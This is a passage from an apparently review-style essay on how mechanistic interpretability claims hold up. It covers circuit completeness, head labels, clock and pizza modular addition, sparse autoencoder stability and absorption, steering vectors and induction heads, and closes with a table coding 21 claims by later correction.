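The cause of the failures is less certain. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the IOI circuit become active when the sentence mentions something romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Six of the ten worst pairs in their main test fit this pattern, but four of those six involve the same sentence about Erica, Justin and a kiss. The remaining four pairs involve a basketball. The two researchers report further evidence for the pattern, but these ten pairs alone would not establish it.

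The greater-than circuit held up best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. The errors arise because the replacement activations come from a year ending in 01, which allows nearly every end year, whereas a war starting in a year such as 1694 has only a few possible end years.

Sampling can also show how common failures are. According to the paper's calculations, about 1,050 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile from above with 95% confidence, if the researcher uses the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a tighter margin takes about 31,000. Neither bound limits the single worst case or covers prompts unlike those in the dataset, which for IOI contained only eight objects.

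Wang and colleagues had found one such gap themselves. The circuit identifies the giver by detecting which name appears twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They had correctly inferred from the circuit where the model would fail, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the extra name, and the published account doesn't explain what happens when they do.

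### Labels that fit only some of the time

The description of a single component can be incomplete in the same way. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, rechecked the labels of attention heads in published circuits after an automated system disagreed with some of them. One head in Pythia-160m was labelled a "previous token head", but on 150 examples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

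The head probably performs the function it is named for far more often than it would by chance, since a head can usually choose among many earlier tokens, so the label has some basis. The original researchers also gave it that label for the IOI task, while the recheck used general text. But the name suggests a fixed function, and the head does something else more than half the time.

The second case is a circuit in Llama-7B that tracks which object is in which box. Its discoverers described 40 heads as "value fetchers" that retrieve the right object. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. They checked whether each head attended most to the right object, whether its output favoured a wrong one, and whether replacing its output made the right answer more likely, which would mean the head had been making that answer less likely. Some heads did not behave as the label predicts,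 and a label can fit a group on average even when some members do the opposite.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Small networks trained on a single mathematical task should be the easiest to explain completely. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 10 = 6).

In their account, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle θ_a = 2πka/p, where p is the number of hours and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. It uses several circles with different values of k. To add two angles, it multiplies their sines and cosines and combines the products, as in

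cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a · cos θ_b − sin θ_a · sin θ_b

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

Later that year, Zhong and colleagues described a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the first algorithm the clock and the second the pizza. Instead of adding the angles through products, a pizza network averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

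cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) · (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

The midpoint lies on the line at half the sum of the two angles, so doubling its angle gives the answer. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the numbers 1 and 3 are at 30° and 90°. Their midpoint is at 60°, and doubling this gives 120°, the position of 4.

The method works badly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction carries little signal. The network has to rely on other circles, where the same two numbers lie closer together. In its idealised form, the pizza algorithm scores an answer as

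|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| · cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

Both algorithms place numbers on circles, and both produce scores that follow a cosine and peak at the right answer. A researcher who checked only those two things could mistake the pizza algorithm for the clock algorithm. The clock score does not depend on the gap between the inputs, but the first factor of the pizza score does. That factor is 0.87 for inputs 1 and 3, and 0.26 for 1 and 6.

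Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on the same task could learn either algorithm, and that some ran several procedures in parallel. This narrows the Fourier account without refuting it, since Nanda and colleagues had described a real algorithm in the networks they studied. But because a network can run more than one algorithm, a researcher who finds one still has to check how much of the output it accounts for.

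### Matrices or cosets

The dispute about group multiplication is harder to settle by looking at the network's output. A group is a set of operations that can be performed in sequence, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing b and then a.

Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent each operation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued that they instead track cosets, which are subsets of the group with a particular structure. One example is the set of all rearrangements that move the object in position 2 to position 4. Lan and colleagues use these two contradictory studies to argue for better auditing.

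A simple case shows how the same data could support both. Write a as a matrix P(a) with a 1 in row i and column j if a moves the object in position j to position i, and 0 otherwise. Doing b and then a corresponds to multiplying the matrices:

P(ab)_ij = Σ_k P(a)_ik · P(b)_kj

Suppose that a neuron's activation equals the entry in row 4, column 2 of P(a). One researcher can correctly report that the neuron holds a matrix entry, and another that it is active exactly when a belongs to the coset of rearrangements that move 2 to 4. Their disagreement is then about what the network does with that number next, which can't be determined from either observation.

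Real networks can also use matrices with entries other than 0 and 1, so the two descriptions don't always match this neatly. In a third paper, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues gave a fuller account that combined parts of both.

The third paper also used its explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the trained network. This is a demanding test of completeness because the proof must assume that any unexplained part lowers accuracy as much as it could. If the explanation leaves out too much, the guaranteed minimum is too low to be useful. The method gave a strong guarantee for some of the networks but not all.

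### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers usually interpret an SAE's latents and set aside the error, the part of the activation that the latents fail to reconstruct. In the fully trained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used as their reference, the error was 15% of the variance at one layer, but its size doesn't show whether it matters. Smith and colleagues' probe scored lower on reconstructed activations, which suggests that the error can contain exactly the information a user needs.

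An SAE can also reconstruct an activation well and still have a latent that doesn't activate on some text that matches its label. Chanin and colleagues named one cause "feature absorption". In their best-known example, a latent appears to detect words that start with S but doesn't activate on the word "short". A more specific latent for "short" activates instead, because it has absorbed the information about the first letter.

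The training objective can reward an SAE for leaving a general latent off on a specific word. Suppose the activation for "short" is u + v, where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, u for "starts with S" and v for the word itself. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both active at strength 1, so its sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. An SAE whose "short" latent points along (u + v)/√2 needs only that latent, at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. It can still use the "starts with S" latent for other words that start with S while leaving it off for "short".

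Researchers usually name a latent by looking at texts where it is active, which can't reveal absorption. The words that activate it may all start with S even if it misses other words that do. To find the misses, researchers need to start from a list of words that begin with S and count how many activate the latent. Lan and colleagues recommend this kind of check, followed by interventions to test whether absorption explains the misses. A safety monitor that relied on one latent would miss cases in the same way, and its correct alarms would not reveal them.

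Patrawala and colleagues suggest another reason a list of active latents can mislead. If the next layer reverses part of what a layer has just written, some of the latents describe content that the model soon removes. They suggest this may explain why some latent descriptions are vague and why steering often needs extreme amplification, but their evidence is much stronger for the reversal itself than for these consequences.

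### Reporting the remainder

Some newer work makes the unexplained part visible. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The features come from a more interpretable replacement for the model's MLPs. Error nodes in the graph represent whatever the replacement fails to reproduce, so a reader can see when an important path begins in an unexplained part of the computation. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did. The researchers reported that the method gave them a satisfying account of the model's behaviour on only a minority of the prompts they tried.

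*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) first decomposes the output exactly into contributions from individual attention heads, but describes this as only an accounting identity. The contributions add up to the output by definition, so their sum doesn't test the explanation. The paper measures coverage by ablating every head outside a 79-head circuit, which left the model with about 60% of its margin for the right answer.

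Adding 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words brought the total to 189, and this larger circuit outperformed the intact model. The paper attributes the improvement to the exclusion of late heads that, on balance, lower performance. A summary that reported only the larger circuit's score would wrongly suggest that the circuit left nothing out.

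## Repeat the finding on other data, models and sizes

An explanation can account for nearly everything a model does on one dataset and still fail on another. If a finding fails on new inputs, the explanation described the data as much as the model. If it fails when the model is retrained with a new random seed, it depends partly on the original training run. If it fails in a larger model or one from another family, the claim covers only the models in which it held.

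### New inputs: one neuron, several meanings

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often look at the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this for neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron the wrong label.

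Bolukbasi and colleagues tested 25 random neurons on four collections with 624,712 sentences in total. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a top-ten list, meaning the sentences with the highest activations, or a random draw. Both saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random draws. Like neuron 221, these neurons showed different patterns in different collections, with an average of 2.5 per neuron across the four. Random directions in the activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 27 of 33 lists, so a readable top-ten list is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

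Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along a direction may therefore sit together at the edge of one region and tend to share a topic. In another dataset, the sentences at the edge are about something else. The top sentences clustered more for neurons with a pattern than for neurons without one, but the scores were only 0.026 and 0.010 on a scale that goes up to 1, so clustering is probably only part of the explanation. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

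A top-ten list from the Quora collection covers 0.006% of its sentences. It doesn't show what the neuron does at moderate activations, or which sentences fit the pattern but don't activate it. To look at the full range, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five bands by activation and counted words in each band. Within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common from band to band for 23–30% of all neuron-word pairs. This happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce, since a random ordering of the bands would show such a trend in a single collection only 1.7% of the time. These results support a narrower version of the claim that directions in BERT track concepts. Some directions do so in all four collections, but mostly for common words like "can" and "if", and a top-ten list is a poor way to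 find them.

A finding that holds across varied data is less likely to reflect the quirks of one source. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one specific next word, using prompts from at least two parts of a large mixed dataset. However, the paper leaves activity outside the neurons' top range to future work, so those neurons may do something else when they are only moderately active.

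### New inputs: simplified models

Researchers also simplify a model's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model simplified in this way still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

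Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing key and query vectors. When the researchers reduced these vectors to four dimensions, the model still made almost the same predictions on bracket structures that had appeared in training. On new structures, the original model remained nearly perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did badly in some cases at depths of 11 and 12, which the original handled although they were absent from its training data.

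The simplified vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Coarse information may be enough on familiar strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) isolates the effect in a small experiment on a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When only the two main directions of variation were kept, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature unless at least four were kept. A feature's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

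A different simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring token, the model handled deep nesting slightly better than the original. Someone studying the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

The gap also appeared in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when a single attention head was simplified and the model had to predict a name that had occurred earlier in the code. The original and simplified models agreed on 75% of these predictions in Java and on as few as 61% in the other languages.

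Méloux and colleagues warn that incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements. This applies here too, because such explanations can diverge without limit on new data. Friedman and colleagues accept that fitting the simplification to more varied inputs would help in some cases. The simplification could still drop a feature that matters but varies little.

### A new seed: different latents from the same data

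If an SAE's latents were simply the features the model uses, the random weights it starts from should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed.

Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose searched for the one-to-one pairing with the greatest overall similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions, which determine what activates a latent, and once with the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. When nine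 SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A researcher using only the other SAE would not have found it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

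Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that high consistency is achievable, reporting a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This score is the average cosine similarity over all matched pairs, so it can't be compared with a 42% share of latents that pass a threshold. About 17% of their pairs had a similarity below 0.58. The researchers also chose each design's settings to maximize consistency, so 0.80 is a best case.

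Their theoretical argument rests on a known result about sparse codes. Let A be the matrix of latent directions, and suppose that no two different codes f and f′, each with at most k active latents, give the same activation:

Af = Af′ only if f = f′

Suppose two dictionaries have this property and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations exactly, using k active latents for each activation. Then they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. TopK SAEs fix k, but in practice they never reconstruct the activations exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two of them will learn the same directions.

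The studies also disagree about which designs are stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the older design, which penalises the total activation. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. One possible reason is that the SAEs of the older design in Song and colleagues' experiment had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average. Another is that an SAE can be more stable but reconstruct less accurately. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found almost no unstable latents in the older design, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK with about the same number of active latents.

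Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, which let them estimate how often each latent reappears in other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation rather than to phrases or broader meanings.

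As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. On a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, so measuring stability can identify a random network when the usual interpretability score does not.

### Do matching latents do the same thing?

Two latents can point in nearly the same direction and be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* therefore compares what happens when a researcher removes a latent with what happens when the researcher removes its match from an SAE with another seed. If δ is the first change in the model's output and δ′ the second, then

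error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

The experiments used the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, with 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, and the pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when the researcher shuffled the matches among trained latents.

The results also show how lenient the usual similarity threshold is. At the layer where the SAE sits, the corresponding error is

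1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how closely the latents' activity agrees across inputs, and r is the ratio of their strengths. Take two latents that are always active together and equally strong, so that r and ρ are both 1. With c = 0.7 the error is 0.6, more than twice the limit, and c has to reach 0.875 for the pair to pass. In the experiments, 59–89% of the pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 passed the output test, and no pair below that did. If language models behave similarly, which nobody has shown with this test, even the 30% and 42% overstate how many latents are interchangeable.

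| Study | Model | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Same partner in both pairings, similarity at least 0.7 | 30% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | The same | 42% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Average similarity of all matched pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 with any latent | 75% of latents, averaged over runs |
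| *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* | DINOv2 and SigLIP | Removing either latent has nearly the same effect | 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs |

An SAE can score well on the usual quality measures long before it has trained on enough data for its individual latents to support a claim. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction and on probing with a single latent, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

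The evidence still supports the claim that SAEs find some directions that the model learned in training and that other SAE runs also find, but not the claim that a single SAE lists the model's features. Before publishing a claim about a particular latent, a researcher can train a few more SAEs and check whether the latent reappears and whether removing it still has the same effect.

### New prompts and model families: steering vectors

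Researchers usually judge a steering vector by its average effect, which can hide a lot of variation across prompts. Suppose a vector meant to make a model more cautious raises the cautious answer's logit by 2 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%. The average effect is +0.8, so the vector seems to work, even though it makes the model less cautious on 40% of prompts.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effects of steering vectors varied widely between prompts. They computed vectors for dozens of behaviours from pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing the behaviour and one not, then measured the effect on each prompt separately. For some behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the prompts. Some of the variation came from irrelevant features of the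 answers, such as which option letter the desired answer had. A vector can push the model toward "A" as well as toward the behaviour, so it helps or hurts depending on whether the desired answer is "A".

Tan and colleagues' steering vectors often still worked when the prompts changed, but for several behaviours a reasonable rewording made them fail. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one of their two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, also tended to be easy to steer in the other. This suggests that the reliability of steering depends partly on the behaviour and the dataset, not just on the model.

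Two models are too few to establish how widely a method works. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, whereas the original studies had used only a handful of models. The methods' success varied greatly, and many models showed no improvement or got worse. Tan and colleagues had tested different methods, so this result doesn't directly measure how well their steering vectors would work in other model families. But it does undermine the practice of testing a steering method on one or two models and describing it as a method for language models in general.

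Neither study overturns the original claim that adding a direction can change a model's behaviour, but the claim holds only for particular behaviours, prompts and models. Researchers can show these limits by reporting the share of prompts for which the behaviour moves the wrong way.

### Larger models: induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" appears early on and "Harry" appears again later, the head attends to the word that followed the first "Harry" and makes "Potter" more likely. The head that caused the largest gap in Friedman and colleagues' code models seems to have been an induction head.

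Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. They measured it as

score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads at test time from small attention-only models greatly reduced in-context learning, meaning how much the models benefited from extra text. This was causal evidence, and they could also work out how the heads operate in these models. They did not run these ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those models, the main evidence was that induction heads formed in the same short period of training in which in-context learning suddenly improved. Something else that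 developed in that period could have caused the improvement. They acknowledged this and rated their evidence as weaker for large models.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used ablations to compare induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The output of a function vector head represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. When the models had to learn a task from a few examples, their performance depended mainly on the function vector heads, most clearly in the larger models.

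The two studies measured different things. A model can predict token 500 better than token 50 just by reusing earlier names and phrases, which induction heads are good at. To learn to give opposites from three examples, it has to work out a rule, because the answer isn't in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt's result is therefore evidence against induction heads as the main mechanism for learning tasks from examples, but it doesn't show how much these heads contribute to Olsson and colleagues' score in large models.

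Much of the original account is still valid, including the causal evidence from small models, and induction heads exist in models of many sizes. Induction heads may also help to produce the function vector heads that replaced them in the explanation. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads started out as induction heads earlier in training, and they speculate that induction makes the more complex function vector mechanism easier to learn.

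### What a toy result has to predict

Small and artificial settings are still useful, even though their results often change with scale, because researchers can know the right answer and repeat an experiment a hundred times with little compute. This let researchers trace modular addition through a whole network and demonstrate superposition in a toy model. But a toy model only shows that a mechanism is possible. To be evidence about a real model, it has to predict something measurable in that model that the researchers didn't put in by hand, and preferably something rival explanations don't predict.

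Song and colleagues made such a prediction for SAEs using artificial data in which some features were common and many were rare, as words are in ordinary text. Only the common features came out much the same in every run. They then found the same relation in Pythia-160M, where the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents were also less active than the stable ones. The relation was less clear in Paulo and Belrose's results, where many unshared latents were more active than latents that all their SAEs shared.

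The prediction mostly came true, but it is a weak test of Song and colleagues' explanation that SAEs give rare features too few latents. A simpler explanation, that rare features appear in too few training examples, predicts the same relation. A better test would vary the number of latents and the amount of data separately and check which changes the similarity for rare features.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a toy experiment to explain why some latents are unstable across runs. They trained SAEs on 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the points in a plane. If the same holds in a real model, its unstable latents should change from run to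 run but stay within a shared subspace.

The subspaces recurred in GPT-2, but they match the toy setup only loosely. The plane in the toy setup takes up 2 of 32 dimensions, while the unstable latents in GPT-2 spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy setup does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

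A shared subspace also doesn't provide a substitute for a missing latent. In the vision experiments, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested whether a weighted sum of all the latents in another SAE could reproduce a latent's effect. In each setting, at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of weakly matched pairs passed. This doesn't refute the mechanism, because fixed weights may be too simple to undo a change of directions, but it does mean that a claim about an unstable latent can't simply be transferred to the subspace around it.

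Olsson and colleagues' results in small attention-only models led to two predictions about large models. The first was that induction heads would also appear in large models at about the time that in-context learning improved, and they did. The second was that in-context learning would depend on these heads, and testing this required an ablation in the larger models. Yin and Steinhardt ran one and found that few-shot learning depended mostly on other heads.

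## Which features of the original claims went with later correction

If skipping checks leads to corrections, claims that skipped more checks should have fared worse. A comparison of 21 claims supports this for intervention, but the support for the other checks is weaker or absent.

### Coding 21 claims

Each row of the table is one claim, so a study can appear twice. Each claim is coded as it was first stated or, for a common practice such as reading attention heatmaps, as early papers typically used it. "Yes" means that the check is relevant to the claim but the original work did not report it. "No" means that the original work reported the check, and "Partly" means that it reported only a weak or incomplete version. A dash means that the check isn't relevant to the claim.

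An intervention counts only if its result could have contradicted the claim in question. A null baseline can be a random network, arbitrary labels, or the same intervention on unrelated parts of the model. A single dataset counts as a single setting. Completeness matters only for claims to describe a whole mechanism or a component's whole meaning.

| Claim | Null baseline missing | Competing baseline missing | No intervention | One intervention design only | One model or toy setting only | Completeness untested | Outcome |
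|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation maps show what an image classifier relies on | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No | – | Overturned |
| High probe accuracy shows that a model uses a property | Yes | – | Yes | – | No | – | Overturned |
| Contrast-consistent search finds what a model knows | Yes | No | Yes | – | No | – | Overturned |
| Othello-GPT stores the board nonlinearly | No | No | Yes | – | Yes | – | Overturned |
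| High automated scores show that SAE latents are learned features | Partly | – | Yes | – | No | – | Reinterpreted |
| Networks trained on group multiplication multiply matrices | – | – | No | No | Yes | Partly | Reinterpreted |
| Attention weights show the reasons for a prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No | – | Narrowed |
| Attention is not explanation | – | Yes | No | No | No | – | Narrowed |
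| A BERT neuron's top sentences show its meaning | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Narrowed |
| SAE probes beat probes on raw activations | – | Partly | – | – | Yes | – | Narrowed |
| Removing dependency labels destroys most of BERT's accuracy | No | – | No | Yes | Yes | – | Narrowed |
| A circuit of 26 heads carries out the IOI task | Partly | – | No | Yes | Yes | No | Narrowed |
| Middle-layer MLPs store facts | No | – | No | Yes | No | Yes | Narrowed |
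| Induction heads do most in-context learning in large models | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Narrowed |
| A small network does modular addition by the clock algorithm | – | – | No | No | Yes | No | Narrowed |
| Steering methods work on language models in general | – | – | No | – | Partly | – | Narrowed |
| SAE latents steer poorly | – | No | No | Yes | Partly | – | Narrowed |
| BERT uses parts of speech and grammatical roles | No | – | No | Yes | Yes | – | Upheld |
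| Othello-GPT uses an internal board | No | – | No | Yes | Yes | – | Upheld |
| Other heads compensate when the name movers are gone | – | – | No | Yes | Yes | – | Upheld |
| Induction heads form in models of many sizes | – | – | – | – | No | – | Upheld |

The clearest pattern, in the intervention column, is that later work overturned only claims that had not been tested by an intervention that could have contradicted them. Of the eight claims without such a test, later work overturned four, narrowed three and reinterpreted one. Of the eleven with one, it narrowed seven, upheld three and reinterpreted one. These tests seem to make a claim less likely to be flatly wrong, but not less likely to be too broad.

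All five claims without a null baseline needed correction too. But all five also lacked an intervention, so the table can't show which omission mattered.

Claims tested in only one setting were not corrected more often than claims tested in several. Later work corrected 8 of the 11 claims that rested on one model, dataset or toy setting, and 7 of the 8 that rested on more than one. This may be because claims about attention or probes in general gave critics many places to look for a counterexample. Relying on a single intervention design did not distinguish corrected claims from upheld ones either, since three of the four upheld claims relied on only one.

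All six claims of a complete mechanism or a complete meaning needed correction. The original researchers had tested two of them, the IOI circuit and the clock algorithm, for completeness.

Four studies appear twice in the table, each with one upheld claim and one corrected claim. The two rows for the BERT study are identical apart from the outcome. In each pair, the upheld claim is that something exists or has an effect, while the corrected claim adds a size, a format, a boundary or a leading role. The corrected claims concerned how much BERT depends on grammatical roles, how Othello-GPT stores the board, which heads do the IOI task, and how much of in-context learning induction heads explain. The wording of a claim therefore predicted whether it was corrected at least as well as most of the table's columns did.

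Later work narrowed critical claims as well as the claims they criticized. For example, it narrowed "attention is not explanation" and the finding that SAE latents steer poorly.

### What the record leaves out

In the table, 17 of 21 claims needed correction. This rate can't be used to estimate how often interpretability findings fail, because researchers are more likely to check famous claims, and a check that finds a fault makes a better paper than one that confirms the claim. As a made-up example, suppose 300 of 1,000 published claims are faulty. Researchers check the 40 that look most doubtful and find that 32 are faulty. They publish all 32 corrections but only 2 of the 8 confirmations. The published correction rate is then 94% (32 of 34), although only 30% of all the claims are faulty.

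Selection can also distort the columns. A missing baseline is easy to add, so critics look for papers without one. If the new baseline doesn't undermine the claim, they may have nothing to publish. Missing baselines would then be associated with correction in the published record even if they were no more common among faulty claims than among sound ones.

Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone coding these claims today knows how they turned out, and a missing check looks obvious once someone has run it and the claim has failed. In the row for Othello-GPT's nonlinear board, for example, the original researchers did run an intervention, and only the later discovery of a linear board showed that it hadn't tested this claim. If that row's intervention cell were "No", the column would have an overturned claim under each answer.

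The rows aren't independent either, because some come from the same study. Claims that an SAE lists a model's features have no row because early papers stated them in too many ways. Nobody knows how many claims remain untested. A proper estimate would require taking a random sample of published claims, coding them before anyone retests them, and then retesting every one. Joshi and colleagues' pilot coded the wording of claims but did not retest them.

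### Avoidable errors or too many explanations

Each gap in the table can be read as a separate mistake that the researchers could have avoided. Leavitt and Morcos made a version of this case in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020). They argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, using saliency maps and single-neuron selectivity as case studies. They proposed turning each intuition into a hypothesis specific enough to be falsified.

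Méloux and colleagues, in their paper on dead salmons, suspect a deeper cause, non-identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if no rival would produce the same measurements. Writing D(E) for the measurements that explanation E predicts, this means that

D(E) = D(E′) only if E = E′

If the condition fails, a researcher can measure everything correctly, pass every test that uses those measurements and still choose the wrong explanation.

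If avoidable errors explain the corrections, each correction should trace back to a particular skipped check, and claims that pass every check should mostly survive. If non-identifiability explains them, careful studies should still need correction, competent teams should reach incompatible explanations of the same network, and many corrections should leave the original measurements intact.

Avoidable errors explain several of the corrections well. Testing Guided Backpropagation on a randomised classifier was enough to reveal its flaw, and comparing SAE probes with a better baseline reduced their early advantage. Both cases can be explained without a theory about the limits of explanation.

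Non-identifiability describes other episodes better. The clock account included interventions and a completeness test, but other networks trained on the same task turned out to use the similar-looking pizza algorithm. Two teams also gave contradictory accounts of how networks perform group multiplication. None of the six columns records whether a rival explanation fits the same data, although asking that question led to several of the corrections.

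Neuroscience has had the same trouble for decades, so carelessness among machine-learning researchers probably doesn't explain all of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to it recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect overstated the region's own contribution.

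Another of their examples shows that researchers can resolve the ambiguity. Before a mouse moves, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Recordings alone can't show whether each half maintains this activity alone, the two keep redundant copies, or each depends on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay preceding the movement. This suggested that the halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other's activity.

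The experimenters in the mouse study chose interventions for which the rival accounts predicted different results. Leavitt and Morcos's demand for falsifiable hypotheses requires the same thing, so the two explanations overlap. Every check rules out some rival explanations, but it is still unclear whether the standard checks rule out enough of them.

The table can't settle that, because no claim about a mechanism passed every check that applied to it. The evidence suggests that skipped checks account for most of the overturned claims, while non-identifiability better explains why well-tested claims were so often narrowed or reinterpreted. A researcher whose claim has passed all six checks can therefore be fairly confident that the effect is real, but less confident that their description of it is the only one that fits.

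### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A 2026 dispute about single neurons raised the same questions about a claim that is still unsettled. The dispute goes back to a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated concepts. If many neurons are like this, a network can't be understood one neuron at a time.

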